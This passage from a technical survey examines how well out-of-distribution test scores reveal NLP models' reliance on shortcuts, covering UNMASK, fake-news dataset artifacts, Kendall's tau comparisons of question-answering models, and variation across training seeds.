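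The effect also depended on how reliably the cue predicted the task. The researchers tested this with another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. When all the training questions with this instruction were factual, the instruction raised search calls on the harder math problems by 21.7 points. When 80% were factual, the increase was 11.7 points, and at 70% it was zero. This threshold is surprisingly high, because in the simple theory of gradient descent, a cue gains some weight whenever it agrees with the label more than half the time. The threshold may not hold elsewhere, since the researchers used one small model and trained it only once for each setting.

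### Finding cues without a list

The code-like cues show that a correlation in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, therefore looks for correlations first and then checks which ones a classifier uses. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "never". Each pattern is written as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text. The system keeps patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the training data.

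GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right answer. If the classifier now gives a lower probability to the label associated with the pattern, it was using the pattern. This is the reverse of a contrast set, where the edit changes the right answer but keeps the pattern.

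On MNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, without anyone naming them in advance. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it makes the odds of a contradiction about ten times as high. Across two film-review datasets, UNMASK tested 13 patterns, all sentiment words, and the classifier used none of them. Sentiment words correlate with the labels because they express the opinion the task is about.

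The same experiments also tested the models on SNLI, an inference dataset often used as an OOD test for models trained on MNLI. RoBERTa scored only 4 points higher than BERT on SNLI (84.3% versus 80.1%), but 22 points higher on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT with a method that discounts the patterns they had confirmed. Its SNLI score barely changed (80.1% to 80.0%), but its HANS score rose by 12.6 points, with a spread of several points between training runs. The SNLI scores therefore did not show that the retrained version relied much less on word overlap.

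UNMASK finds only patterns that fit in a yes-or-no line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. Its rewrites often remove several patterns at once, which can make each one look more important than it is.

### When an ordinary cross-dataset test exposes a shortcut

Some ordinary tests do expose a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines ISOT, a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. Its genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore recognize the publisher's style instead of judging whether a story is true. Verma also trained a classifier on the articles' subject labels alone, and it made no errors because genuine and fake articles share no labels.

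Verma removed these labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, then trained DistilBERT (a small version of BERT) and a simpler classifier based on word counts. The F1 score here combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.

| Test articles | F1 of DistilBERT | F1 of the word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.999 | 0.991 |
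| Later dates | 0.992 | 0.977 |
| Different topics | 0.259 | 0.807 |

Testing on later articles exposed no failure because Reuters's writing style had not changed. Testing on other topics exposed a failure and reversed the ranking of the two classifiers. Part of the drop in scores came from the lower share of fake articles, which was 12% on other topics compared with 46% in the random split. When Verma restored the original proportion, DistilBERT's F1 rose to 0.69 and the other classifier's to 0.94, so the ranking stayed reversed. DistilBERT's score of 0.9995 on validation data from the training topics did not reveal the failure.

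Both classifiers also did little better than chance at ranking the short political statements in the LIAR dataset by how likely they were to be false. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the statements average 18 words and even a classifier without shortcuts could hardly tell from the text alone whether they are true.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports a similar failure and blames the length of the texts. In one Urdu dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on it labeled 99.7% of the articles in a second dataset as fake. Articles there average about 165 words whether real or fake, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would do just that. Its accuracy was 50.1%. (Haroon gives an average F1 of 0.005 over the two classes, but that is the F1 for real articles alone. The average would be about 0.34.)

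Length is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't confirm it. Cutting all articles to 50 words lowered the F1 score on the first dataset only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model could do nearly as well with most of the length difference gone. Haroon didn't use the second dataset to test the model trained on shortened articles, which would have been the natural check.

The evidence for sarcasm is weaker still. Haroon describes a model trained on tweets as collapsing on longer forum posts, but says elsewhere in the paper that a technical error prevented this test from being completed. Sarcastic and ordinary tweets have the same average length, so length was not a useful cue for the model to learn. A model trained on forum posts had an F1 of 0.642 on tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets. The Urdu result and Verma's show that a cross-dataset test can reveal a serious failure,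 but finding the cue that caused it still takes a controlled test.

### When nobody knows what the model has read

Verma could choose unfamiliar topics because he knew what he had trained the classifiers on. Developers of large language models often don't disclose their pretraining text, so an outsider can't tell whether a test set is out-of-distribution. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so a typo would be out-of-distribution for this model.

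They also used an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. When every word had a typo, the small model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. Researchers could use this count to estimate how unfamiliar a text is without seeing the training data, but they would need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

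The same kind of test is harder to interpret with released models. Suresh and colleagues added typos to 5% of the words in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The web is full of typos, however, so the models' training data surely included many. A typo can also destroy information needed to answer the question.

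Checks for test items in pretraining data are incomplete even when the data is public. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the data of an earlier OLMo model for exact 13-word sequences from the test sets, a method that misses paraphrases. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and about 72% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. When a model's training data isn't public, researchers can ask the model to fill in a missing word from a test item. In the first version of this check, Qwen3.8-27B got 43% to 70% of the words right on tasks with paired sentences, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. It got only 23% to 35% right when the word appeared nowhere else in the item.

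A model can't have memorized an item written after its training ended. But its training data may include many similar items, such as those in the MNLI training set with all its cues, so a new item isn't necessarily OOD. Later models may also train on new items once they are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are keeping theirs private until publication.

### From a test item to real use

Doing well on a test for one shortcut is weak evidence that a model avoids others. RoBERTa relies less on word overlap than BERT does, but in Ravuru and Srivastava's toxicity experiments its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. The best training method also depended on the shortcut. The method that helped BERT most on HANS was among the weaker ones on CivilComments.

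A controlled test also doesn't measure how often a cue will mislead in use, because its designers chose how many of its items would mislead. Separate scores for items where the cue helps and items where it misleads are more useful than an overall score, since a developer can combine them with a count of misleading cases in real data. But these scores may not carry over to real data either. HANS sentences, for example, are short and artificial, and a model might handle overlap differently in a contract or a news report. Researchers can instead split an ordinary validation set by whether the cue misleads, which at least measures reliance on the cue in natural text.

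## A direct comparison in question answering: benchmark rankings and measured shortcut reliance

A controlled test can show that a model uses a particular cue, but not whether an OOD score would also reveal this. To find out, Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten question-answering models by their scores on each of five OOD test sets and by their reliance on five known shortcuts, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. The rankings from TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA agreed fairly closely with the shortcut ranking. Those from SearchQA and Natural Questions hardly agreed with it and were a worse match than the ranking from in-distribution SQuAD scores.

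### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance on a shortcut by splitting existing test questions into two groups. One such shortcut is choosing an answer that appears near words from the question. For each of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set, a program counts the words between the right answer and the nearest question word. The paper sets the dividing line at seven words, which leaves 1,651 questions in the group where models do worse.

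Suppose a model gets 88% of the "near" questions right and 80% of the "far" ones. The relative drop is 8/88, or about 9%. The published figures are lower than this calculation would give because the method allows for chance. It draws 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group, then subtracts the top of the worse group's accuracy range from the bottom of the better group's. Here the ranges would be roughly 86% to 90% and 77% to 83%, so the measured gap is about 3 points, or 3.4% of 88%. If the ranges overlap, the measured reliance is zero. The result is therefore a lower bound, and a model that scores near zero could still have a real gap of several points.

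Mikula and colleagues report the gap in points, while Štefánik and colleagues convert it to a relative drop. A gap can have causes other than a shortcut, such as harder questions in one group. To check this, Mikula and colleagues applied the measure to SQuAD's human annotators and found a considerable gap only for answer length. Most models' gaps on that feature were about the same size as the humans'.

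A model's general accuracy also affects the measure. Suppose every model makes three times as many errors on far questions as on near ones. A model with error rates of 8% and 24% has a relative drop in accuracy of 17%, and a better model with error rates of 4% and 12% has a drop of 8%. The second model's measured reliance is about half as large, though the ratio of far errors to near errors is the same.

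### The models and the shortcuts

Five of the ten models were among the thirty most downloaded for question answering on Hugging Face in April 2025, and together had more than 2.4 million downloads a month. Štefánik and colleagues trained the other five, using the same procedure for each. They required the downloaded models to have been trained only on SQuAD, but the names of all five refer to SQuAD 2.0, a version that adds questions the passage can't answer. The description of one of these models, deepset's *roberta-base for QA*, confirms that it was trained on SQuAD 2.0. The researchers trained their own models on the original version, so the two groups also differ in their training data.

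The five shortcuts are listed here with the lowest and highest drops among the ten models:

- Question-word distance, or choosing an answer close to words from the question: 4.1% to 11.6%.
- Answer length, or expecting an answer of a certain number of words: 10.2% to 16.8%.
- Entity match, or choosing the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "who": 1.1% to 3.7%.
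- Keyword match, or choosing an answer that shares rare words with the question: 0.2% to 3.6%.
- Shared words, or expecting the answer to contain words from the question: 0.1% to 1.5%.

Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models by their reliance on each shortcut, then averaged the five ranks to get an overall ranking. In this ranking, ELECTRA-large relied on shortcuts the least and BERT-base the most.

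### How well the rankings agree

The table gives Kendall's τ between each test set's ranking of the ten models and the overall shortcut ranking. It also shows how many of the 45 model pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. The few remaining pairs are ties. The pair counts and the last column are new calculations from the paper's published ranks.

| Test set | τ with shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Partial τ, given SQuAD score |
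|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 | 0.59 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | 0.52 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 | 0.60 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 | – |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 | −0.01 |

Recalculating τ from the ranks reproduces all six values. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but both are higher than the values calculated from the ranks.

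Štefánik and colleagues also averaged the OOD results and got a τ of 0.76. They conclude that a large collection of OOD sets, like the one Awadalla and colleagues used, isn't necessarily better than one well-chosen set. But their "average OOD" column includes SQuAD, since the published averages match the scores only if SQuAD is counted as a sixth test set. Without SQuAD, τ falls to 0.72. The change comes from a single pair of models and doesn't affect their conclusion, but it leaves τ for the OOD average only slightly above SQuAD's 0.70.

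With only ten models, τ has to be large to be distinguished from chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*, two unrelated rankings of ten items will reach a τ of 0.511 at most 2.5% of the time. The values for SearchQA and Natural Questions are well below that, so they can't be distinguished from zero. The other four are above it. But that threshold assumes the ten models are independent, and several are closely related, including three English RoBERTa models and two multilingual ones, so the real threshold is probably higher.

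The difference between TriviaQA and SQuAD is much less certain than the difference between either of them and zero. One has three more pairs of models in the right order and two fewer in the wrong order than the other. Some of those pairs are close to ties. For example, a distilled multilingual model beat T5-large on SQuAD by 86.19% to 86.11%, a difference of about eight questions.

The averages also combine very different results for different shortcuts. For question-word distance, τ was 0.82 with AdversarialQA, 0.81 with SQuAD, 0.78 with TriviaQA and 0.72 with NewsQA. For answer length, no test set had a τ above 0.29, and Natural Questions had −0.47, so models that did well on it tended to rely more on answer length. For the other three shortcuts, TriviaQA's τ was between 0.33 and 0.42. A developer could use TriviaQA to find models that rely less on question-word distance, but SQuAD would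 do about as well, and neither would help much to detect reliance on answer length.

AdversarialQA's close agreement on question-word distance fits the way its creators collected the questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions about SQuAD's passages and kept only those a model got wrong. The instructions told the writers to avoid words from the passage, which makes it harder to find the answer by matching words between the question and passage. The longest run of words shared by the question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the new questions that RoBERTa got wrong.

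This procedure could disadvantage models related to those the question writers had to beat: BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with different random settings, it still got only about 16% of the questions written against RoBERTa exactly right. In the comparison by Štefánik and colleagues, RoBERTa-large ranks second in avoiding shortcuts but fourth on AdversarialQA. It also ranks fourth on TriviaQA, whose questions were not written to defeat it, so the effect on this ranking may be small.

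### Choosing the best model

A developer usually wants to find the best model rather than rank them all. Štefánik and colleagues point out that the rankings agree well on the weakest models but less well on the strongest. They write that three of the five OOD sets put a different model first than the shortcut ranking does, but their published ranks show four. DeBERTa-large is first on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, and T5-large is first on NewsQA and Natural Questions. Only SearchQA, with a τ of 0.25, has the model least reliant on shortcuts in first place. On SQuAD, ELECTRA-large and DeBERTa-large are tied.

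According to the paper, a developer who chooses a model by its performance on NewsQA or Natural Questions could end up with one that relies on shortcuts 23% more on average. The published scores put the increase at 29%, because the average drop is 4.65% for T5-large and 3.61% for ELECTRA-large. Both percentages make the difference sound bigger than it is, because the two drops are only about one percentage point apart.

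About three quarters of that difference comes from answer length, the feature on which humans also do worse. T5-large writes out its answer instead of marking it in the passage, so a long answer gives it more chances to miss an exact match by a word. Without answer length, the average drop is 2.1% for T5-large and 1.8% for ELECTRA-large. T5-large relies slightly less than ELECTRA-large on question-word distance and shared words. Whether T5-large was a bad choice therefore depends on whether its trouble with long answers is really a shortcut.

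### What the OOD score adds

Since a developer already has the SQuAD score, a test set with a high τ may still have little incremental validity. Kendall's τ has a partial version, which NIST's *Partial Kendalls Tau Correlation* defines with the same formula as the ordinary partial correlation. TriviaQA's τ with the shortcut ranking is 0.809, SQuAD's is 0.705, and the τ between TriviaQA and SQuAD is 0.764, so

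partial τ = (0.809 − 0.705 × 0.764) / √((1 − 0.705²)(1 − 0.764²)) ≈ 0.59

This is much higher than in the hypothetical case at the start, where the OOD score added almost nothing. On this measure, scores on TriviaQA, NewsQA and AdversarialQA all provide information about shortcut reliance that the SQuAD score lacks, but that information may mostly reflect the models' size.

Five of the models are "large" versions and five are smaller "base" versions. In the published shortcut ranking, every large model is less reliant than every base model. That accounts for 25 of the 45 pairs, and anyone can order those correctly by reading the models' names. The rest are comparisons between two models of the same size class:

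| Ranking by | Large against base (25 pairs) | Same size class (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA score | 25 right, 0 wrong | 15 right, 4 wrong |
| SQuAD score | 21 right, 4 wrong | 16 right, 2 wrong |

TriviaQA's whole advantage over SQuAD comes from pairs that differ in size. Between models of the same size class, SQuAD did slightly better. A developer who sorted the models by size and then by SQuAD score would get 41 pairs right and 2 wrong, compared with 40 and 4 for TriviaQA, without running any OOD test. (In terms of partial τ, controlling for size instead of SQuAD score gives 0.56 for both test sets.)

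Model size plausibly affects shortcut reliance. Mikula and colleagues found that moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large reduced the average gap by 1.2 points, the largest improvement among the pretraining choices they compared. If so, the OOD scores correctly identify which models rely less on shortcuts, but they add nothing that couldn't be inferred from model size.

TriviaQA's lead also depends heavily on one model. XLM-RoBERTa-large, which is multilingual, ranks eighth on SQuAD but fifth in avoiding shortcuts, and it appears in three of the six pairs that SQuAD scores misorder. Removing it while keeping the other nine models in the same order raises SQuAD's τ to 0.80 and lowers TriviaQA's to 0.76. Among the five models that Štefánik and colleagues trained themselves, which are the most comparable, SQuAD scores order all ten pairs correctly, and TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA scores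 each order nine correctly.

The comparison unfairly favors SQuAD, because the researchers used the same validation questions to measure shortcut reliance and to calculate the SQuAD score. A model that gets a few extra far questions right by chance will have both a higher SQuAD score and a smaller drop. Chance does not link the OOD scores to the drop in this way. Using one half of the validation set to calculate the SQuAD score and the other half to measure reliance would remove this advantage.

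### How to average the shortcuts

The order of the test sets also depends on how the five shortcuts are combined. Averaging ranks gives each shortcut equal weight, so a difference of a tenth of a point on shared words can matter as much as one of several points on question-word distance. Averaging the drops themselves avoids this, but then answer length dominates, because it accounts for 42% to 65% of each model's total. Another option is to keep the ranks but leave out answer length, since humans show a similar gap. These alternatives give the following values of τ, again calculated from the published figures:

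| Test set | Average rank, as published | Average drop | Average rank without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

SearchQA and Natural Questions stay far behind in every version, so the finding that some popular OOD sets are poor guides to these shortcuts holds however the results are averaged. The order of the other four datasets changes, though. With average drops, SQuAD is nearly level with TriviaQA and ahead of AdversarialQA and NewsQA. When answer length is excluded, SQuAD is level with NewsQA and well ahead of the other two. These ten models therefore give little reason to think any of the five OOD sets is better than SQuAD at identifying models that avoid shortcuts.

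### Shortcuts shared between datasets

An OOD test might miss a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the OOD data. To investigate this, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each of the six datasets and used SQuAD's validation questions to measure each model's reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

| Dataset | Average drop of a model trained on it | τ when used as a test set |
|---|---|---|
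| AdversarialQA | 2.79% | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 3.09% | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 3.17% | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22% | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% | 0.81 |
| SearchQA | 16.21% | 0.25 |

The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. Even the model trained on AdversarialQA relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts, and the one trained on NewsQA relied significantly on four. (The main comparison left out two of the seven because they weren't significant for most of the models.) A model can therefore learn SQuAD's shortcuts without being trained on SQuAD, which suggests that the same cues are correlated with the right answer in the other datasets too.

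The factor of five may be inflated. SQuAD's questions are unfamiliar to a model trained on TriviaQA, so the model probably gets fewer of them right. The same 8-point gap is a 9% drop from 88% but a 16% drop from 50%. The paper doesn't give these models' accuracies. But Mikula and colleagues had found the same tendency using gaps in points, which don't have this problem. Their RoBERTa-large model had larger gaps on every shortcut when trained on TriviaQA than on SQuAD. Training on AdversarialQA reduced its reliance on every shortcut where the SQuAD-trained model had a larger gap than humans.

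How TriviaQA was built may explain part of this. Its creators automatically matched questions written by trivia enthusiasts to documents, assuming that a document containing the answer's words also answers the question. *TriviaQA* (2017) reports that this assumption holds more than 75% of the time. In the remaining cases, the document contains the answer but nothing that supports it, so a model can fit the example only by using surface cues. According to TensorFlow's *search qa*, SearchQA's creators also started with existing question-answer pairs, then added about 50 snippets of text per question from Google. Search engines favor text that contains the query's words, so the answer may often be near question words. These experiments did not test either explanation.

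TriviaQA is thus among the worst of the six datasets for training but has the highest published τ as a test. Natural Questions is about as good as SQuAD for training but is the worst as a test. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that a dataset's quality for training does not predict its quality as a test.

According to the theory, the models that rely most on shortcuts should have an advantage on TriviaQA if the shortcuts give right answers there. Yet the models that rely on them least did best. The most likely explanation is that these models are better readers in general, which raises their TriviaQA scores more than not using the shortcuts lowers them. The size comparison fits this explanation. If it is correct, TriviaQA ranks these ten models well without exposing their shortcuts, but it could rank them badly if they were equally good readers and differed only in their reliance on shortcuts.

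### Why two of the test sets did so badly

Štefánik and colleagues looked for features that might explain which datasets make good tests, including the number of examples, the length of the passages and their format. They noticed that the two worst test sets have unusual formats. SearchQA separates its snippets with special markers, and the passages in Natural Questions contain references. They suggest that scores on these sets mainly reflect how well a model handles the format. This is a guess based on two datasets, and they didn't test it, for example by removing the markers and running the models again.

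Some of the published scores support it. XLM-RoBERTa-large and the distilled base model from the same family scored within 0.7 points of each other on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA. On Natural Questions, the large model scored 44.1% and the smaller one 64.6%. A 20-point gap on only one dataset is hard to explain by reading ability or by shortcuts that both models could have learned from SQuAD. Something specific to Natural Questions, or to how the researchers ran the test, must have affected the large model.

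It isn't clear what that test contained. The paper links to a version of the dataset that pairs each question with an entire passage. In the example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions*, the "answer" to a question about the unit of the electric field is a whole paragraph, and there is no separate field for a short answer. Models that mark a few words could hardly match a paragraph exactly, yet they scored between 44% and 68%. The researchers must have taken short answers from somewhere else or processed the data in a way they don't describe. The τ of 0.09 therefore may not apply to the Natural Questions test that other researchers use.

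If format is the cause, the low τ values are partly a problem of test preparation, and cleaning up the passages could fix it. But rankings from different OOD sets also disagree in natural language inference, so unusual formatting in question answering can't be the only reason.

### Changing one model's reliance

Comparisons between models of different sizes and families can't separate shortcut reliance from general ability. Another experiment by Mikula and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They trained one model, BERT-base, on SQuAD with methods meant to reduce its reliance on a particular shortcut, and measured both that reliance and its OOD scores.

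Confidence regularization trains a model to be less confident on examples that a shortcut could solve. When Mikula and colleagues used it against the question-word distance shortcut, the model's reliance on that shortcut increased by 1.1 points, even though its average F1 on three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, rose by 2.8 points. That F1 gain would normally count as evidence that the method had worked. When they used it against the word-overlap shortcut, reliance rose by 0.9 points and the average OOD score rose by 1.5.

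Simple resampling, which repeats examples from the smaller of the two groups until both are equally common in training, had the opposite result. It was the only method that lowered reliance on every shortcut, but it also lowered the average OOD score by 0.45 points. A developer choosing by OOD score would have rejected it and kept a method that sometimes increased reliance.

Most of the misleading gain for question-word distance came from Natural Questions, where the score rose by 7.5 points. The score on AdversarialQA rose by 1.4 points and the score on TriviaQA fell by 0.5, so a developer who looked only at TriviaQA would have had a slight warning. For the word-overlap shortcut, the AdversarialQA score fell by 0.7 points and the TriviaQA score rose by 1.4. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences of about a point could easily be chance. This experiment is still better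 evidence than the ranking of ten models about what happens when a developer tries to fix a shortcut, because it keeps the model's size and type the same.

### From SQuAD's questions to other models and real use

All ten models belong to a generation that developers fine-tuned for a single task. Mikula and colleagues also tested two models that follow written instructions and needed no fine-tuning on SQuAD. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had gaps almost as small as the human ones on average. T0, which was not trained on SQuAD, had larger gaps than the models fine-tuned on it. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't reliably remove these gaps, but two models from 2022 are weak evidence about current systems, which write free-form answers and were trained on far more text.

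The comparison also covers only shortcuts that researchers had already found. There were seven in question answering, and five were significant in most of the models. Štefánik and colleagues considered repeating the study for natural language inference but knew of only three shortcuts there, too few for a useful ranking. An OOD score might reflect reliance on a shortcut that nobody has looked for, and this comparison would not detect this.

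The advice to choose an OOD set carefully is hard to apply, because Štefánik and colleagues could identify the good sets only by measuring shortcut reliance first. A developer who has those measurements can use them to choose the model and doesn't need the OOD ranking. The measurements require only SQuAD's validation set and a short program for each shortcut. If nobody has described a shortcut, a developer can't write the program or tell which OOD set to use.

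Shortcut reliance is also only a proxy for deployment failure. About 16% of SQuAD's questions are far, so a gap of 8 points between near and far questions lowers a model's overall accuracy on SQuAD by only about 1.2 points, but it would lower accuracy more wherever far questions are more common. Štefánik and colleagues measured the gap but had no records of the questions people asked these models or how often the models got them wrong.

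## Repeated training runs: whether one out-of-distribution result predicts another

Developers rarely know in advance how real data will differ from their training data. A good score on one OOD set is more useful to them if it reflects general robustness, because the model should then do well on other OOD sets too. In most experiments that checked this while holding the model fixed, results on one OOD set poorly predicted results on another.

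Comparing different models is a weak test of whether one out-of-distribution result predicts another, because better models tend to do better on everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on MNLI. The larger models scored higher on MNLI, and the four models ranked in the same order on SNLI, HANS and three other inference datasets, so Kendall's τ is 1 for every pair of these datasets. But ranking the models by size or by MNLI score gives the same order. To remove differences in ability, researchers can train the same model many times or follow one model through its training.

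### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, both set by a random seed. The researchers tested all 100 copies on HANS, the challenge set for shortcuts based on words that the two sentences share.

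| Test items | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where lexical overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, where the subsequence heuristic misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, where the constituent heuristic misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The copies were within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI but up to 50 points apart on the lexical overlap items. Accuracy varied even more, from 0% to 66%, on a simple kind of overlap item that swaps the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. Every copy scored at least 93% on items where relying on overlap gives the right answer. All the copies therefore relied on overlap, but to very different degrees, and their MNLI scores were not useful for predicting which relied on it most.

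The wide range is partly due to how HANS is built. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variation between runs into a part from items going right or wrong independently and a part from items going right or wrong together. If a model had an independent 50% chance on each of 1,000 items, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. If it were equally likely to get every item right or every item wrong, the standard deviation would be 50 points.

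BERT's overall score on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 points across training runs, compared with the 0.10 expected if items had varied independently. Many HANS items come from the same template, so a run that learns to handle one template gains on all its items. The differences between runs are therefore real, but they may concern only a few sentence patterns. On MNLI, the variance was much smaller, and independent variation accounted for more than half of it.

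Differences between runs also grow on test sets without templates, so templates aren't the whole explanation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 1,000 times and estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for images like the training data and 0.257 for sketches. Jordan found larger variation on all three test sets that differed from the training data but could not explain it.

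### Two parts of one challenge set

A copy of BERT that avoids one HANS shortcut doesn't necessarily avoid the others. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) blended the weights of pairs of the 100 copies in varying proportions. The blends did about as well on MNLI as the originals for some pairs and worse for others, which sorted the copies into two clusters.

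Copies that did well on the constituent items tended to fall in the cluster that relied more on lexical overlap. Choosing a copy by its constituent score would therefore tend to select one that did worse on the lexical-overlap items, even though both kinds of item belong to HANS. The clusters also differed somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so in-distribution performance was not perfectly constant across copies.

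### Underspecification

If a shortcut raises ID accuracy, training should favor it in every run, and every resulting model should have the same weakness. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes another source of failure. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ID data but behave differently elsewhere. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed can then determine which of these models a run produces.

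D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's main test. Across these models, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with an uncertainty interval from −0.14 to 0.27.

This doesn't contradict the strong correlations across varied models, because ID scores within one point of each other can't predict much. But it means that an OOD test can have high incremental validity when a developer has to choose between copies of the same model, such as copies with similar MNLI scores but different HANS scores.

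D'Amour and colleagues also ran 11 further OOD tests on the same 100 models, many of them made by altering MNLI items, for example with spelling errors or a meaningless phrase. None had a rank correlation with HANS above about 0.2, including two that test word overlap, as HANS does. The tests apparently measured different things. Noise alone can't explain the low correlations, since two versions of the spelling test, built from different genres of text, had a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

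Pretraining contributes to the differences too. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT agreed on 88.3% of the HANS items where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. When the pretraining seed also differed, agreement fell to 81.9%.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied this on a larger scale but with very small models. They pretrained 278 copies on geometric facts about cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning questions never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and the OOD questions always did. The median copy got 89% of ID questions right, while each copy's best OOD accuracy fell between 7% and 50%. For most of the copies they checked, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the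 pretraining seed.

They also fine-tuned ten public versions of Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. The versions differed only in their pretraining seed. On questions that required combining two separately learned facts, accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%. These experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model's performance depends partly on chance in pretraining, and that a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model may not be able to change this by fine-tuning it again. They don't show that shortcuts caused the failures.

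### Removing the effect of the ID score

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025) directly tests whether one OOD result predicts another in larger models. The researchers fine-tuned four OPT models and three OLMo2 models, ranging from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on either MNLI or SNLI. They used at most 128 training examples and trained each model three times. They repeatedly saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and tested each one on the ID set and seven OOD sets.

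Following a single model keeps its size and pretraining fixed, but its scores on all the sets still tend to rise together as it learns the task. The researchers therefore predicted each checkpoint's OOD score from its ID score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. The partial correlation between two OOD sets is the correlation between their residuals.

This invented example has five checkpoints and two OOD sets, A and B. Each set's expected scores lie on the straight line that best fits its actual scores.

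| Checkpoint | ID score | Score on A | Expected on A | Residual on A | Score on B | Expected on B | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 55 | +1 | 53 | 52 | +1 |
| 2 | 65 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 4 | 75 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 61 | 64 | −3 |
| 5 | 80 | 74 | 75 | −1 | 71 | 68 | +3 |

Both OOD scores rise throughout training, with a correlation of 0.87. But checkpoint 4 did better than expected on set A and worse than expected on set B, while checkpoint 5 did the opposite. The differences between actual and expected scores on the two sets have a correlation of −0.65, so a developer who used set A to choose between checkpoints with similar ID scores would tend to choose ones that do worse on set B.

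With straight lines, this gives the same answer as the partial correlation formula. The researchers mainly used flexible curves because OOD scores don't always rise in a straight line, but they found that the choice made little difference.

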